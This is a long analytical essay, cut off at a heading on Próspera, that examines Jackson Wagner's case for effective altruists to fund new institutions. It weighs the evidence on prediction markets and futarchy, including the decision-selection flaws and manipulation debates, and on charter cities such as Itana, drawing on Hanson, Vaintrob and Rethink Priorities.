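# Jackson Wagner's proposals for institutional reform: prediction markets, futarchy, land value tax, voting and charter cities

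## Wagner's case for building new institutions

Jackson Wagner is a Colorado engineer and scriptwriter who argues that societies should try out new ways of making collective decisions, and that philanthropists should support these trials. Five proposals recur in Wagner's writing. In prediction markets, people trade contracts whose payouts depend on a future event, so the prices serve as forecasts. Under futarchy, which the economist Robin Hanson devised, voters or their representatives would set a country's goals and prediction markets would determine the policies. A land value tax applies to the value of land but not the buildings on it. Approval voting lets each voter support any number of candidates. Charter cities are new cities with the power to write many of their own laws.

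Wagner argues for these proposals mostly on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Its members divide the world's problems into "cause areas", such as global health or the risks of advanced AI, and debate which should get additional funding. One of the smaller areas, improving institutional decision-making, concerns how governments and other large organisations make decisions. Wagner also calls it "civilizational adequacy", meaning a society's ability to recognise and solve its important problems.

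### The writer and the writings

In an older forum profile, Wagner describes working on satellite navigation at Xona Space Systems. In the current one, Wagner describes writing scripts for Rational Animations, a YouTube channel about AI, the far future and related subjects. Wagner also mentions in a LessWrong comment having been an aerospace engineer, "albeit not a very good one". Wagner writes as an enthusiast and openly mixes political taste with argument.

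Wagner devoted two full pieces to charter cities, an essay in July 2023 and a video script in February 2024. None of Wagner's EA Forum posts from 2021 to 2024 is an essay devoted to prediction markets, futarchy, land value tax or approval voting. Wagner's views on those come from comments, asides in pieces on other subjects, and a work of fiction, Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*. That piece presents an entry Wagner wrote with Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley for a contest in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, asked for hopeful futures with advanced AI. The entry took second place, according to *Imagine A World*, the institute's podcast series on the entries. Much of what follows relies on comments, which are a weaker commitment than an essay.

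### The argument

The most compact statement dates from the discussion under *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), by So8res, the LessWrong name of the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Soares argued that a small AI disaster would not jolt governments into acting sensibly, since Covid-19 had not. Wagner shared the despair and wondered why it did not make people keener on inventing better governments. With some gaps filled from the introduction to the contest piece, the reasoning goes like this:

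1. Present institutions handle hard problems badly.
2. Better designs exist on paper, and hardly anyone has tried them.
3. If a small trial succeeded, other cities and countries would copy it.
4. EA work on institutions mostly seeks influence inside the ones we already have.
5. So the cause area needs a "second pillar" that pilots new ones.

Wagner wants EA to back these pilots in a "hits-based" way. EA funders use the phrase for backing many long shots, expecting most to fail and a few to succeed well enough to justify them all. Under this approach, supporters don't have to show that futarchy will probably work. The value of a trial is roughly the chance that it succeeds, times the chance that others copy it, times the gain if they do, and that gain could be enormous. But Wagner gives no figure for either chance, and a large enough potential gain can make almost any long shot look attractive.

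In another forum comment, Wagner proposes raising institutional reform to the top tier of causes, beside global health, biosecurity and animal welfare, while keeping AI in first place. That is a big rise for a field with few completed trials. But the claim is more modest than the rhetoric about inadequate civilisation might suggest, because Wagner wants the work to run alongside technical AI research rather than replace it.

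### What Covid-19 is evidence of

Wagner's main evidence that present institutions fail is the pandemic, and he quotes at length from Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist. Gwern argues that the pandemic was about as easy to handle as a global catastrophe can be. Respected people had warned of one for decades, there were historical precedents, the virus took months to spread, and travel bans, contact tracing and home-made masks were cheap. Most of the world failed anyway, and Gwern accuses the American health agencies of making things worse to protect their own authority.

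Soares points to the aftermath. Gain-of-function research alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. Soares sees no great economic interest behind it, only a few researchers who think it "cool", yet by October 2022 the world was nowhere near banning it. A commenter called Vaniver added that the United States had stopped funding such work in 2014 and then let the moratorium lapse, and that a Senate bill to make the moratorium permanent had stalled.

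These cases show governments failing, but it is much less clear that bad design is the cause. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI developments, replied to Soares that a government can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another, even when the first is objectively harder, and that Covid-19 is a single example. He tentatively suggested the Y2K computer bug and the ban on biological weapons as cases that went better. Commenters on the EA Forum copy of *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* brought up asteroid tracking and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. According to one of them, success seems to depend on whether the harm might reach the decision-makers personally, how suddenly it arrives, whether a response is ready, and whether the story is easy to tell. These factors vary from issue to issue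 under the same constitution, so design cannot be the whole explanation.

Some of the successes may also make governments look more capable than they are. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, recalled research by the philosopher Anders Sandberg which concluded that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons had turned out to be of limited use in modern war, and industry had good substitutes for the gases that were destroying the ozone layer.

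Ordinary politics explains part of the American record. One EA Forum commenter said that President Biden's Build Back Better plan lost its $30 billion for pandemic preparedness because advocates had enough friends in the administration to get the money onto the agenda but too little public support to keep it there. Another pointed out that Congress had still approved smaller sums. A third, who had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic, concluded that influence was easy to get and that too few people were trying.

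Wagner could reply that a system which works only when a danger is vivid and convenient has a design fault, and that prediction markets would help with the dull, distant dangers that politicians neglect. Nobody in the exchange quite makes this argument, but I find no better defence of the premise there.

Supporting this claim would require a comparison of countries. Gwern mentions in passing that some places did halt the virus, but Wagner does not ask which ones or how they were governed. None of them used futarchy or liquid democracy (in which people vote on issues themselves or delegate their vote to someone they choose). Their success suggests that familiar kinds of government can halt a virus.

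### Untried designs, and whether success spreads

The claim that better designs have hardly been tried fits some of the five reforms better than others. Land value taxes and approval voting have already been used in practice. Wagner wrote, while drafting the video script, that no charter city had yet had a trial at scale. Futarchy is somewhere between the two, as Hanson reports in Overcoming Bias' *Futarchy Futurism* that it is "now finally seeing some substantial trials", 25 years after its invention.

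A long wait of that kind can mean that the world has overlooked a good idea, or that people looked and saw a problem. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the large EA funder Open Philanthropy, raised a version of this worry when Wagner asked about new institutions in the comments on *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022). Karnofsky thought the goal was good and was glad that people were working on it. But he answered that it is really hard to pick out a reform that would improve decisions across the board, because the long-run effects of something like a new voting system shift as its surroundings change. He preferred to work out which specific measures would reduce the biggest risks, and then to look for institutional changes that would help with those. Small trials partly answer this worry because they replace prediction with observation, but a method that suits a town of volunteers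 may work differently once billions of dollars depend on it.

Wagner's argument has the least support for the idea that successful reforms will be copied. In the contest story, regions imitate one another's successful reforms because they want the same economic growth, and each improvement makes the next easier to adopt. The story is fictional, and Wagner warns in a note at the end that in the real world nobody can wait for better governance to happen by itself, and that ideas like futarchy need people to persuade organisations and find uses that work. Wagner also concedes that the wider effects of charter cities are uncertain and says they will be hard to gauge without trying a few.

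Special economic zones, areas where a country applies different business, tax or customs rules, are a rough precedent, and Wagner's remarks about them both support and weaken the case. Many developing countries have set up such zones, so governments do imitate each other. But Wagner counts only "a couple times" when the zones changed the world, with Shenzhen in China as the example, so most countries that copied the policy did not get the same result. Competition also gives rulers a reason to copy whatever brings in investment, which may not be what makes a government wiser about pandemics or AI.

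### Working inside and building outside

The inside approach, as Wagner describes it, is to win posts and influence in prestigious institutions and reform them from there. In the 2022 comment, he mocks it as passing "weaksauce" bills on behalf of future generations. ChristianKl, a LessWrong user, objected at once that EAs had created the forecasting site Metaculus and that EA money had partly funded the betting site Manifold, and asked what EA money was going into those bills. Wagner conceded that EA was not putting huge effort into such bills and that the most notable forum post on the subject was a complaint about one.

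ChristianKl's examples weaken the premise but don't refute it, because EA organisations and Wagner want forecasting for different purposes. EA organisations like it because it helps them answer their own questions, such as how likely a given risk is. Wagner wants prediction markets to become "the primary way that society answers important questions" in many fields. A grant to a forecasting site serves the first purpose and may do very little for the second.

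A commenter who does institution-focused research made the best case for patient work inside existing institutions, on the EA Forum copy of Soares's post. The commenter wrote that activists outside EA expect a significant reform to take six to ten years, with many failures on the way. An eight-year, $100 million campaign by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures contributed a good deal to the law that lets Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people, negotiate drug prices. The commenter thought EA had seen little success because it had invested too little in strategy, variety and patience. The commenter also warned against excitement over isolated wins, such as a voting reform in a single jurisdiction, which is close to what Wagner hopes to see more of.

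Reforming existing institutions is not cheap, but it has a record that gives a funder some idea of the cost and the odds of success. Experiments outside those institutions have little record to judge by. To limit the cost, Wagner proposes that investors build charter cities in the hope of profit, while EA supplies publicity and helps the parties coordinate. He says outright that EA's largest donors should not pay for the cities themselves. This makes building new institutions much cheaper than it first sounds. But it still depends on reforming existing ones, because a charter city needs a national government to hand over some of its authority, and a new voting method needs a legislature or a ballot measure. Wagner accepts that all these ideas face political difficulty, and replies that nearly every political reform does. That is true, but a funder choosing between reforms still has to ask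 which faces less of it.

### What EA funders back, and a bet on what comes next

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has moved partly towards Wagner's position. In February 2024, Tereick (2024) announced in *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* that forecasting had become an official grant area, with a team of two. Several commenters doubted that forecasting deserved charitable money at all. More recent thinking in the effective altruism (EA) movement centres on AI. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* urges EA to take on the transition to a society with artificial general intelligence, and lists AI welfare, AI persuasion, concentration of power and space governance among the neglected subjects. Concentration of power at least borders on Wagner's concerns. However, the memo argues for what EA should prioritise and contains little information about where grants have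 gone in 2025 and 2026.

In March 2024, Wagner announced twenty markets in *Wild animal welfare?* (Wagner 2024). They are on Manifold, where people bet with a play currency called mana, and most pay out on whether an emerging cause will receive at least 10 million dollars from EA funders before 2030. Wagner chose that sum as a sign that a cause had moved beyond exploratory research and begun to build organisations, and hoped the prices would show people where to start new projects. Three of the markets concern institutions: approval voting and related democratic mechanisms, charter cities and similar projects, and Georgism, a school of thought named after Henry George that would fund public services mainly from land value.

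Prediction markets are missing from the list because they were already well funded. Wagner names "forecasting & prediction markets", land-use reform and a think tank called the Institute for Progress among the areas that had received more than 10 million dollars from Open Philanthropy alone. By Wagner's own standard, then, EA was already spending seriously on institutions, though seldom on the radical experiments.

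Under the rules of Manifold's *Will Georgism (aka land value taxes) get $10m+ from EA funders*, Wagner adds up public grants that promote land value taxes and related ideas. The market page counts grants from October 2023 to January 2030, but the announcement gives November 2023 to December 2029. Wagner excludes general campaigning for more housing and money from donors he considers merely close to EA, such as Elon Musk, Vitalik Buterin and the Gates Foundation. He will discount investments in Georgist companies because investors hope to get their money back. The latest available price, from an undated copy of the page, is 29%. Trading looks very thin, with the page showing sums of less than 200 mana, so the price reflects the guesses of a few people.

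A busier companion market on Manifold, *Which three cause areas will get the most EA funding before 2030?*, lists eighteen causes. Three will win, so the average cause should trade at about 17%. Georgism stood at 10%, the voting and funding mechanisms at 9% and charter cities at 8%. Mass political campaigning for AI regulation was highest, at 38%.

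## Prediction markets and futarchy

Wagner's five reforms include prediction markets, which use contract prices to inform people, and futarchy, which uses such prices to make decisions.

### From a price to a forecast

Suppose a contract pays $1 if the Democrats win the next election and nothing if they lose, and it trades at 70 cents. Someone who puts the chance of a win at 80% expects to gain 10 cents per contract, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts it at 60% sells. The price settles when nobody with money to spare expects to profit by moving it further, so 70 cents can be read as a collective estimate of about 70%. Over time, money moves from bad forecasters, who drop out, to good ones, who can then bet more.

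Market prices only approximate true probabilities, because fees, the cost of tying up money and traders' dislike of risk all distort them, and a rich trader can move a price further than a poor one. Even so, betting markets have a good record. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2007) cites research in which they beat major national polls at predicting American presidential results 451 times out of 596, and Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its own printer sales six times out of eight. Most such tests cover short periods.

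### Futarchy step by step

Hanson believes democracies adopt bad policies largely because useful information never reaches the people who decide. Under futarchy, elected representatives would define a numerical measure of national welfare, perhaps starting from gross domestic product (GDP) and adding lifespan, leisure, the environment or happiness. Traders in betting markets would judge each proposed bill against this measure.

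Imagine a welfare index that statisticians will publish in five years, and a contract that pays $1 for every point on it. When someone proposes a bill, the process runs like this:

1. The exchange opens two markets in the contract. Trades in the first count only if the bill passes, and trades in the second count only if it fails.
2. People trade. The price settles at $62 in the first market and $58 in the second.
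3. Traders therefore expect the index to be four points higher with the bill than without it, and the bill becomes law.
4. The exchange cancels all trades in the second market and refunds the money. Trades in the first stand until the statisticians publish the index.

A trader who bought at $62 gains $4 if the index comes in at 66 and loses $7 if it comes in at 55. If the bill fails, the trader gets the $62 back. Because of this refund, a buyer in the first market can ignore what would happen if the bill failed, so the price is a forecast of the index if the bill passes.

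Small price differences may be noise, so Hanson requires the markets to favour a bill "clearly". In one version, the price difference must be at least twice the spread between buy and sell offers, in each of two consecutive weeks. A further pair of markets can veto a bill if traders expect it to reduce welfare as representatives will define it a year later. This guards against mistakes in the current definition of welfare that the legislature has not yet had time to fix.

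Hanson wants companies to try futarchy first, on decisions such as whether to dismiss a chief executive, with the share price as the measure. Agencies such as central banks would follow, and then national governments. He describes this as an engineer's attitude, in which a concept with a 5% chance of success deserves work if success would be worth thirty times the cost of trying. Wagner's "hits-based" case for funding new institutions uses the same logic.

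### Why governments have not taken them up

Wagner wants society to use prediction markets to answer its important questions. In early 2022, commenting on a newsletter in which the forecaster Nuño Sempere reviewed 2021, Wagner asked why no country had come close to doing this. American regulators had obstructed the markets for decades, but that could not explain why China, Taiwan and Singapore had not come close either. Wagner suggested five explanations and a remedy for each.

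| Explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Elites everywhere share a culture and pick similar policies | Build up EA until it can influence that culture, advise rulers outside it, or build separate institutions with cryptocurrency and charter cities |
| Markets offend status hierarchies by holding leaders to their word | Grow out of financial markets, which people grudgingly tolerate, through exchanges such as Kalshi |
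| Nearly all the advocates live in English-speaking countries | Fund advocacy groups in places such as Taiwan, Singapore, India and Dubai |
| Governments miss good ideas all the time, for no special reason | Try harder |
| The product is unfinished and has no customer who will pay for information | Make simpler software for companies, cut fees, invest the stakes while bets are open, and persuade governments to subsidise useful questions |

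The first idea is Hanson's, and Wagner found it "a bit conspiratorial". Sempere thought ordinary government failure and the unfinished product were the most likely explanations. Sempere pointed out that Dominic Cummings, an adviser to the British prime minister, had pushed for forecasting in government, and that the result was an inoffensive platform whose questions affected no decisions. But Sempere also thought all five explanations had some merit and saw no clear way to tell them apart.

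### What the betting boom has tested

One of the remedies has since been tested on a huge scale. In the same discussion, Wagner wondered which country would be the first to see $100 million of trading a day on legal platforms. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026) reports that volume for a single week in September, with 80.5% of it on the American exchange Kalshi, or more than $2 billion a day. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) reports more trading in October than in 2024 and 2025 combined. The industry would be enormous even if the October figure were heavily discounted. That figure comes from an AI-written article that relies on the crypto arm of the investment firm a16z, and it is "notional", which normally means that it counts each contract's full payout rather than the smaller sum people paid.

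Most of the recent growth has little to do with important questions. Radde (2026), in *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, found for the Pew Research Center that trading on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket doubled in early summer, mostly because of sport. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, puts trading on this year's elections at $2.7 billion, down from $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections, when the presidency was at stake. If the October figure is even roughly right, trading on the midterms over the whole campaign equalled about 2% of that month's trading.

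Distaste for betting on events has clearly not kept the public away, which counts against the status explanation, at least among ordinary customers. Leaders may still dislike markets that check their promises. The explanation that has held up best is that socially useful questions attract too few customers. An exchange earns its fees from trading volume, and few people will bet on whether a pandemic bill would save lives, however valuable the answer. Sempere had complained in the newsletter that the money in forecasting was in sport rather than in socially useful questions, and billions of dollars have since gone to sport.

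Regulatory disputes over prediction markets are now about gambling rather than whether the markets may exist. The federal regulator forced Polymarket out of the United States in late 2021, but it now has an American exchange. *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (Gouker, 2026) reports that Utah has moved to drop criminal charges against Kalshi, and that New York City Council investigators found deceptive marketing aimed at young users. The investigators also found that young people lost disproportionately compared with older users, as did individual account holders compared with institutions. In theory, the losses of uninformed traders pay informed traders to do research. Society might accept those losses in exchange for better forecasts of epidemics, but at present they mostly fund more accurate odds on games.

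Election odds are free public information of the kind Wagner wanted, but they don't predict what the winner's policies would do. Government use is even more limited. Sempere's newsletter mentions a market inside the American intelligence services, a British forecasting tournament called Cosmic Bazaar, and some work with Czech and Dutch bodies. All of these are advisory, and in 2022 Sempere did not think forecasters were meaningfully driving policy anywhere. An earlier American project, which Hanson helped to design, would have forecast events in the Middle East under different US policies. Officials cancelled it in July 2003 after opponents called it "terrorism futures".

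A commenter on the newsletter offered central banks as a better example, since they increasingly watch market prices when they set interest rates. The commenter also thought that a probability alone is seldom much use to officials, who want to know how their decision would change it. Futarchy is meant to estimate that effect.

### The measure, the money and the long run

Lizka Vaintrob, then an intern at the research group Rethink Priorities, published a long critique of futarchy in 2021 and concluded that EA should not spend resources promoting it. Vaintrob's first objection is to the welfare measure. A simple measure leaves out much of what people value, and markets would approve whatever raises the number. A rich measure that includes, say, survey answers about happiness gives companies a reason to bribe pollsters or to run campaigns that change how people use the word "happy". Vaintrob's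 caricature is a law that makes everyone spend an hour a day handing each other $100 bills to raise GDP. (GDP excludes gifts, so they would have to sell each other something.)

Hanson replies that a great deal already depends on GDP and that most rich countries keep corruption of the figure within tolerable limits. Several agencies could measure the same thing, and the median could be the official figure. He also argues that a noisy measure is no great problem because speculators, unlike teachers whose pay depends on test scores, can live with random error. This last argument addresses noise but does less about people who push the number in a known direction, and futarchy would give them much more to gain from doing so.

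Vaintrob's next worry is that a billionaire could buy a policy by bidding up its price. Hanson answers that when a manipulator trades for reasons other than information, other traders can profit by pushing the price back. He cites laboratory experiments in which manipulators did not make prices less accurate. Vaintrob accepts much of this. In one of Vaintrob's examples, a $100,000 subsidy attracts about $1 million from traders content with a 10% return, so a manipulator would need at least another $1 million to shift the price. But the correction depends on traders recognising the manipulation. If they think the billionaire knows something they don't, they may follow the billionaire's trades instead.

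Long horizons are also a serious problem for anyone who hopes that markets will help with slow and distant dangers. A trader who sees a 10% error in a market that settles next year will correct it. If the market settles in twenty years, almost any other investment pays better, so the error stays. Hanson proposes a chain in which each year's contract depends partly on the official measure for the following year, so that nobody has to wait decades. Extinction is harder still, because nobody would survive to collect on the bet. To address this, he would add to the welfare measure an official estimate of how close the country had come to disaster. That estimate would depend on expert judgement, which futarchy was meant to rely on less.

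Vaintrob also challenges the kind of expected-value argument Wagner uses, arguing that a small chance of a huge gain justifies a trial only if failure would do little harm, and that a badly built futarchy could slide into rule by the rich. This objection is strong against installing futarchy in a national government but weak against small trials that the organisers can stop. Vaintrob allows for such trials and is keen on markets that only advise voters.

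### How a useless bill can look good

The most damaging objection concerns cause and effect. In a simple example, a bill has no effect. The welfare index will be 70 in good times and 50 in bad times, and the two are equally likely, so the right forecast is 60 with or without the bill. The decision-makers know more about the economy than the traders do. They pass the bill 80% of the time in good times, when money is plentiful, and 20% of the time in bad times.

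Traders know about this habit. If the bill passes, there is an 80% chance that times are good, and if it fails, there is a 20% chance. The two prices are therefore:

- **If passed:** 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66
- **If rejected:** 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54

A useless bill appears to be worth twelve points. A bill that lowered the index by ten points would still look better than no bill, at 56 against 54. The traders have made no mistake, and anyone who priced both contracts at 60 would lose money. Each price is a correct estimate of what the index will be if we learn that the bill has passed or failed, but a government needs to know how passing the bill would change the index.

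Hanson lists this among thirty-three design problems and proposes either letting the insiders trade or letting the markets make the decision. In the example, the first remedy closes the gap, because once prices reflect what the deciders know, both contracts trade at 70 in good times and 50 in bad times. The second stops the deciders' private knowledge from influencing the decision, because they no longer make it. In a later post, *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson calls the problem rare and adds that the decision should be made at a brief, announced time, so that no new information arrives between the price and the choice.

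Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that choosing by market price does not solve the problem. Suppose two coins each have a market on whether they will land heads, and the organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Coin A is more likely to land heads, yet traders should pay more for B. If B turns out to always land heads, its price will rise, the organisers will flip it and the buyers will win. If it turns out to always land tails, its price will collapse, the organisers will not flip it and the buyers will get a refund.

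Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, revealing the truth about coin B a day before trading closed, and traders did bid B far above A. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that the distortion occurs only when news arrives after the price is set but before the decision is made. By the close of Bailey's market, the news was out and the prices had corrected. If nobody knows when the decision will be made, Hanson would open a third market on waiting. This is a good answer for news that arrives on a known date, but a weaker one when knowledge emerges gradually from other traders, because the price never reflects all of it.

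The refund causes another problem, which better timing will not fix. Suppose a manager will hire whichever of two developers the market rates as more likely to finish on time, and the market gives A a 60% chance and B 80%. An expert knows that A's true chance is 70%. Correcting A's price earns the expert nothing, because B will get the job and the bets on A will be void. But if the expert also bets against B until B's price falls below 70%, the manager will hire A, the worse developer. The expert can then expect to profit from correcting A's price, and loses nothing on the false bets against B because the exchange refunds them.

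Chen and colleagues, who devised this kind of example, proved a general result in 2011. According to *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), they showed that a market used to make a decision strictly rewards honesty only if the decision is random and every option has some chance of being chosen. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes decision-making by market as a hard problem in general. It cites a related finding by Othman and Sandholm that a neutral and fully informed trader can sometimes profit by bringing about a worse outcome.

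### Deciding some cases at random

The theorem points towards the best-known repair, which is to decide some bills at random. Suppose a government lets a coin toss settle one bill in ten and decides the rest as before. This barely helps if the contracts cover all bills together, because the prices for the useless bill are still 65.4 if it passes and 54.6 if it fails. If the contracts pay out only when the coin decided, both prices are 60, the correct value, because a coin toss is no more likely to pass the bill in good times than in bad. Random assignment works in medical trials for the same reason.

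This repair requires the government to sometimes pass bills it expects to do harm. It can make the random cases very rare, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that traders' rewards then vary wildly and the sponsor's worst possible loss becomes large. Hanson's less harmful version, in *Decision Selection Bias*, is to reject at random about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go through, because failing to adopt a good policy usually does less harm than adopting a bad one.

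Whether this works depends on which rejections the contract covers. In the example, a contract that paid out only on the random rejections would trade at 66, the same price as the contract on the bill passing, and traders would correctly see no benefit in the bill. An ordinary contract on any rejection would still trade near 54.6, because the usual rejections would far outnumber the random ones. One of Hanson's readers raised the same doubt.

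Rare settlement also makes manipulation cheap. One critic on LessWrong imagines a company that wants a government contract, in a system where 1% of markets pay out and officials follow the higher price four times out of five. The company's money is at risk in only one case in 200, so it could afford to stake about 160 times the value of the contract to prop up its price. An honest trader would have to tie up a similar sum to correct the price, with the same chance of being paid. A reader suggested letting traders put up lottery tickets that pay only when the coin toss happens, at about half a cent for each dollar of cover. Honest traders could then afford to correct the price, though the company could buy the same tickets.

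### Organisations that have tried it

Ford ran a large trial of conditional markets in the mid-2000s. Employees bet on whether a proposed car feature would appeal to customers if the company tested it with market research. Prices for features in the low and middle range proved too optimistic. The LessWrong critic suspects the bias described above, with employees reasoning that if managers tested an in-car vacuum cleaner, they must know something in its favour. The evidence is circumstantial, since plain enthusiasm would produce the same pattern.

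On Overcoming Bias, Hanson now expects early success where success has a simple, public measure, such as a company's share price or the price of a crypto organisation's coin. MetaDAO is one such crypto organisation. It is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which its members govern through rules that run on a blockchain, and it uses conditional markets in its own token to accept or reject proposals. A case study in *DAOs of Collective Intelligence?* (2024) found its discussions open and its method well suited to maximising the token's value. That finding concerns the process, and judging the decisions themselves would require comparing MetaDAO with similar organisations that vote, or randomly rejecting some proposals, as Hanson recommends.

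Crypto may also be the easiest setting for futarchy. The LessWrong critic, who thinks futarchy is bound to fail in government, makes an exception for crypto because a token's value depends largely on confidence. Approving a showy project can actually raise a token's price by making traders more confident, but it has no comparable effect on a country's health or wages. Members also don't have to argue over what to measure, because they can use the token price. But *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of people might decide a market's form and the values built into it, with the wider membership approving their choices in a routine vote.

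## Charter cities, land value tax and approval voting

Nearly all trials of futarchy so far have been in companies and crypto organisations. A charter city could try it in governing residents, along with new taxes and voting methods, which is much of the reason Wagner likes charter cities. The finished video script about charter cities is by Wagner and Writer, a pseudonymous forum user who gave feedback on Wagner's draft.

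### A city with its own rules

The economist Paul Romer introduced the idea of charter cities in a 2009 TED talk. Reforming a whole country means fighting everyone who profits from the current system, so Romer thought it might be easier to start on empty land, with laws modelled on those of the best-run places. The host country's constitution, criminal code and treaties would still apply, but the city would write its own rules on tax, business, immigration and civil courts.

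Today's charter city advocates rely on private developers. Schukraft and Bernard describe the process in a 2021 report for the research group Rethink Priorities. The host country sets aside a thinly populated site, a developer acquires the land and builds the infrastructure, and the two jointly appoint a council to make the rules. The developer then leases out plots. Good rules attract firms and residents, which raises the value of the land, so the developer has a financial reason to want good rules.

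Special economic zones are the closest existing equivalent to charter cities. Most are small and focus on one industry, and the national government keeps control of nearly everything beyond tax and customs. A charter city would have many industries, its own civil courts and at least ten square kilometres of land. No place yet fits that description. Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the best-known attempt, and its developers planned it on 58 acres, less than a fortieth of the minimum area.

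Wagner's main example is Itana, a small town for technology workers that the entrepreneur Iyinoluwa Aboyeji is building near Lagos. Nigeria's government keeps electricity cheap, which wins votes, but power companies lose money on the electricity they deliver and are reluctant to deliver more. According to the script, Nigeria has power for less than eight hours a day. If Itana could write its own regulations, it could pay more for reliable power. The project also aims to issue visas quickly and make it easy to register a company.

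In early 2024 Itana was under construction, and its developers still hoped to gain these powers. Mark Lutter, founder of the Charter Cities Institute, a nonprofit that promotes charter cities, had written in 2021 that Nigeria's zone law did not grant enough authority for sustained growth. Without a new law, Itana would be closer to an ambitious economic zone than to what Romer proposed.

Wagner argues that building a whole city to test some business regulations is not excessive, because poor countries will build cities anyway. The United Nations expects 2.5 billion more city-dwellers by 2050, and Lagos has grown from eight million people to sixteen million in twenty years.

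### Benefits beyond the city limits

Wagner is most excited about how a charter city might help people who never move there. The script describes how this could happen through inspiration, competition and experiment.

Hong Kong is the script's example of a city inspiring reform elsewhere. Provinces in mainland China imitated its economic policies, and the resulting growth lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. Schukraft and Bernard doubt that this could happen again on anything like the same scale, because China was enormous and unusually far from a market economy. They add that a leader who allows a liberal city probably believes in liberal policies already, so the city's success may not change that leader's mind. But the leader may still need a visible success to win over colleagues, which is roughly the role Shenzhen plays in the usual account of China's reforms.

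"Governance competition" is pressure on governments to improve because people can leave. If the city next door offers more freedom and safety, a government that mistreats its citizens will lose its best people. But only people who can move create this pressure. Itana is looking for skilled technology workers, who already have more choices than most Nigerians. A government could keep those workers by treating them well, without improving how it treats everyone else.

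The third benefit is that charter cities could try laws that no country has tried. The script mentions liquid democracy, land taxes and prediction markets that advise the city government. Schukraft and Bernard think that learning from such experiments could be very valuable but that charter cities are a slow way to do it. Construction could take a decade, and a fair assessment at least another decade. With only a few cities, all different, it would also be hard to tell which law had produced which result. A reform zone in an existing town could test many of the same laws sooner and at lower cost.

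### The dispute over the draft

Forum user MvK thought Wagner's draft read too much like an advertisement and pointed to the Rethink Priorities report. Another user, titotal, objected that the draft used Romer's Nobel Prize to promote the idea without mentioning that Romer had given up on it, and said viewers who found out later would feel deceived. Wagner conceded that the draft might have come too close to propaganda and added a passage on Romer's failed projects in Madagascar and Honduras.

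The new passage still understates the projects' political troubles. Schukraft and Bernard report that Madagascar had a coup and that the new government denounced the project as treason, whereas the passage says the project collapsed when voters removed the president's party. In Honduras, the government signed an investment deal without the consent of the commission that Romer had agreed to join, which was supposed to oversee the zones. The Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional in 2012, and Congress dismissed the four judges who had voted against them. Romer distanced himself from the project during these disputes.

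Wagner did not add the report's evidence on growth to the script, though that evidence is the more serious problem for it. Schukraft and Bernard rely mainly on a 2017 World Bank study that used satellite images of night-time lights to estimate growth in 346 economic zones. Only 65 zones outperformed their country's average, and the median zone grew slightly more slowly than its country. Few features of a zone's design made much difference to its performance. These findings count against the charter city movement's expectation that better rules will produce growth. But lights are a rough measure of economic activity, and the study left out zones larger than ten square kilometres, which are most like charter cities.

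Schukraft and Bernard then modelled what donors would achieve if their advocacy led to a charter city being founded ten years sooner. The most important input is the growth premium, which is how much faster the city grows than its host country. They set the median premium at zero, in line with the zones, but allowed for a small chance of a very large one. They also assumed that the premium fades by about 2% a year and that the city has a 1–2% chance of failing each year. They gave donors 15–35% of the credit.

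In the model, each dollar of advocacy produces an average of $127 in benefits over fifty years. The charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends produce about $1,000 on the same scale. The model gives charter cities a 5% chance of beating that figure and a 40–50% chance of doing harm, mostly because the city might grow more slowly than the rest of the country. It leaves out all three of the wider benefits, and Schukraft and Bernard ask readers not to take it literally.

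Lutter replied in the Charter Cities Institute newsletter that the growth estimates were too low. He saw a one-in-five chance that a charter city would grow about six percentage points a year faster than its country, and a one-in-twenty chance that the gap would be more than ten points. If a city and its country started equally rich, and the city grew by 8% a year and the country by 2%, the city would be about three times as rich after twenty years. Lutter's main evidence is Shenzhen, where income per person rose from $122 in 1980 to more than $13,000 in 2008. He also doubted that a city could do harm when private investors would bear the losses.

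Lutter accepts that Shenzhen is an extreme outlier, but his argument depends heavily on it. He treats Shenzhen's success as proof that new rules work, while considering ordinary economic zones a poor comparison for charter cities. A study of large, self-governing zones with many industries would help settle the question, but Schukraft and Bernard could not find one.

Lutter saw the early political failures as a sign of promise, because Romer had worked almost alone, the movement had spent less than $10 million in fifteen years, and Honduras had just approved three zones. That view was reasonable in 2021, but within a year Honduras had repealed the law that allowed the zones.

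Schukraft and Bernard estimate that construction would cost between $500 million and $10 billion. Wagner plans to leave that cost to investors, as with Hudson Yards, a huge private development in New York. This does not improve the figure of $127, because the model already counts only the cost of advocacy. The plan also conflicts with the hope for experiments, because investors who may wait decades for a return will usually prefer laws that have worked elsewhere to a first trial of liquid democracy.

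### Tax havens and Próspera

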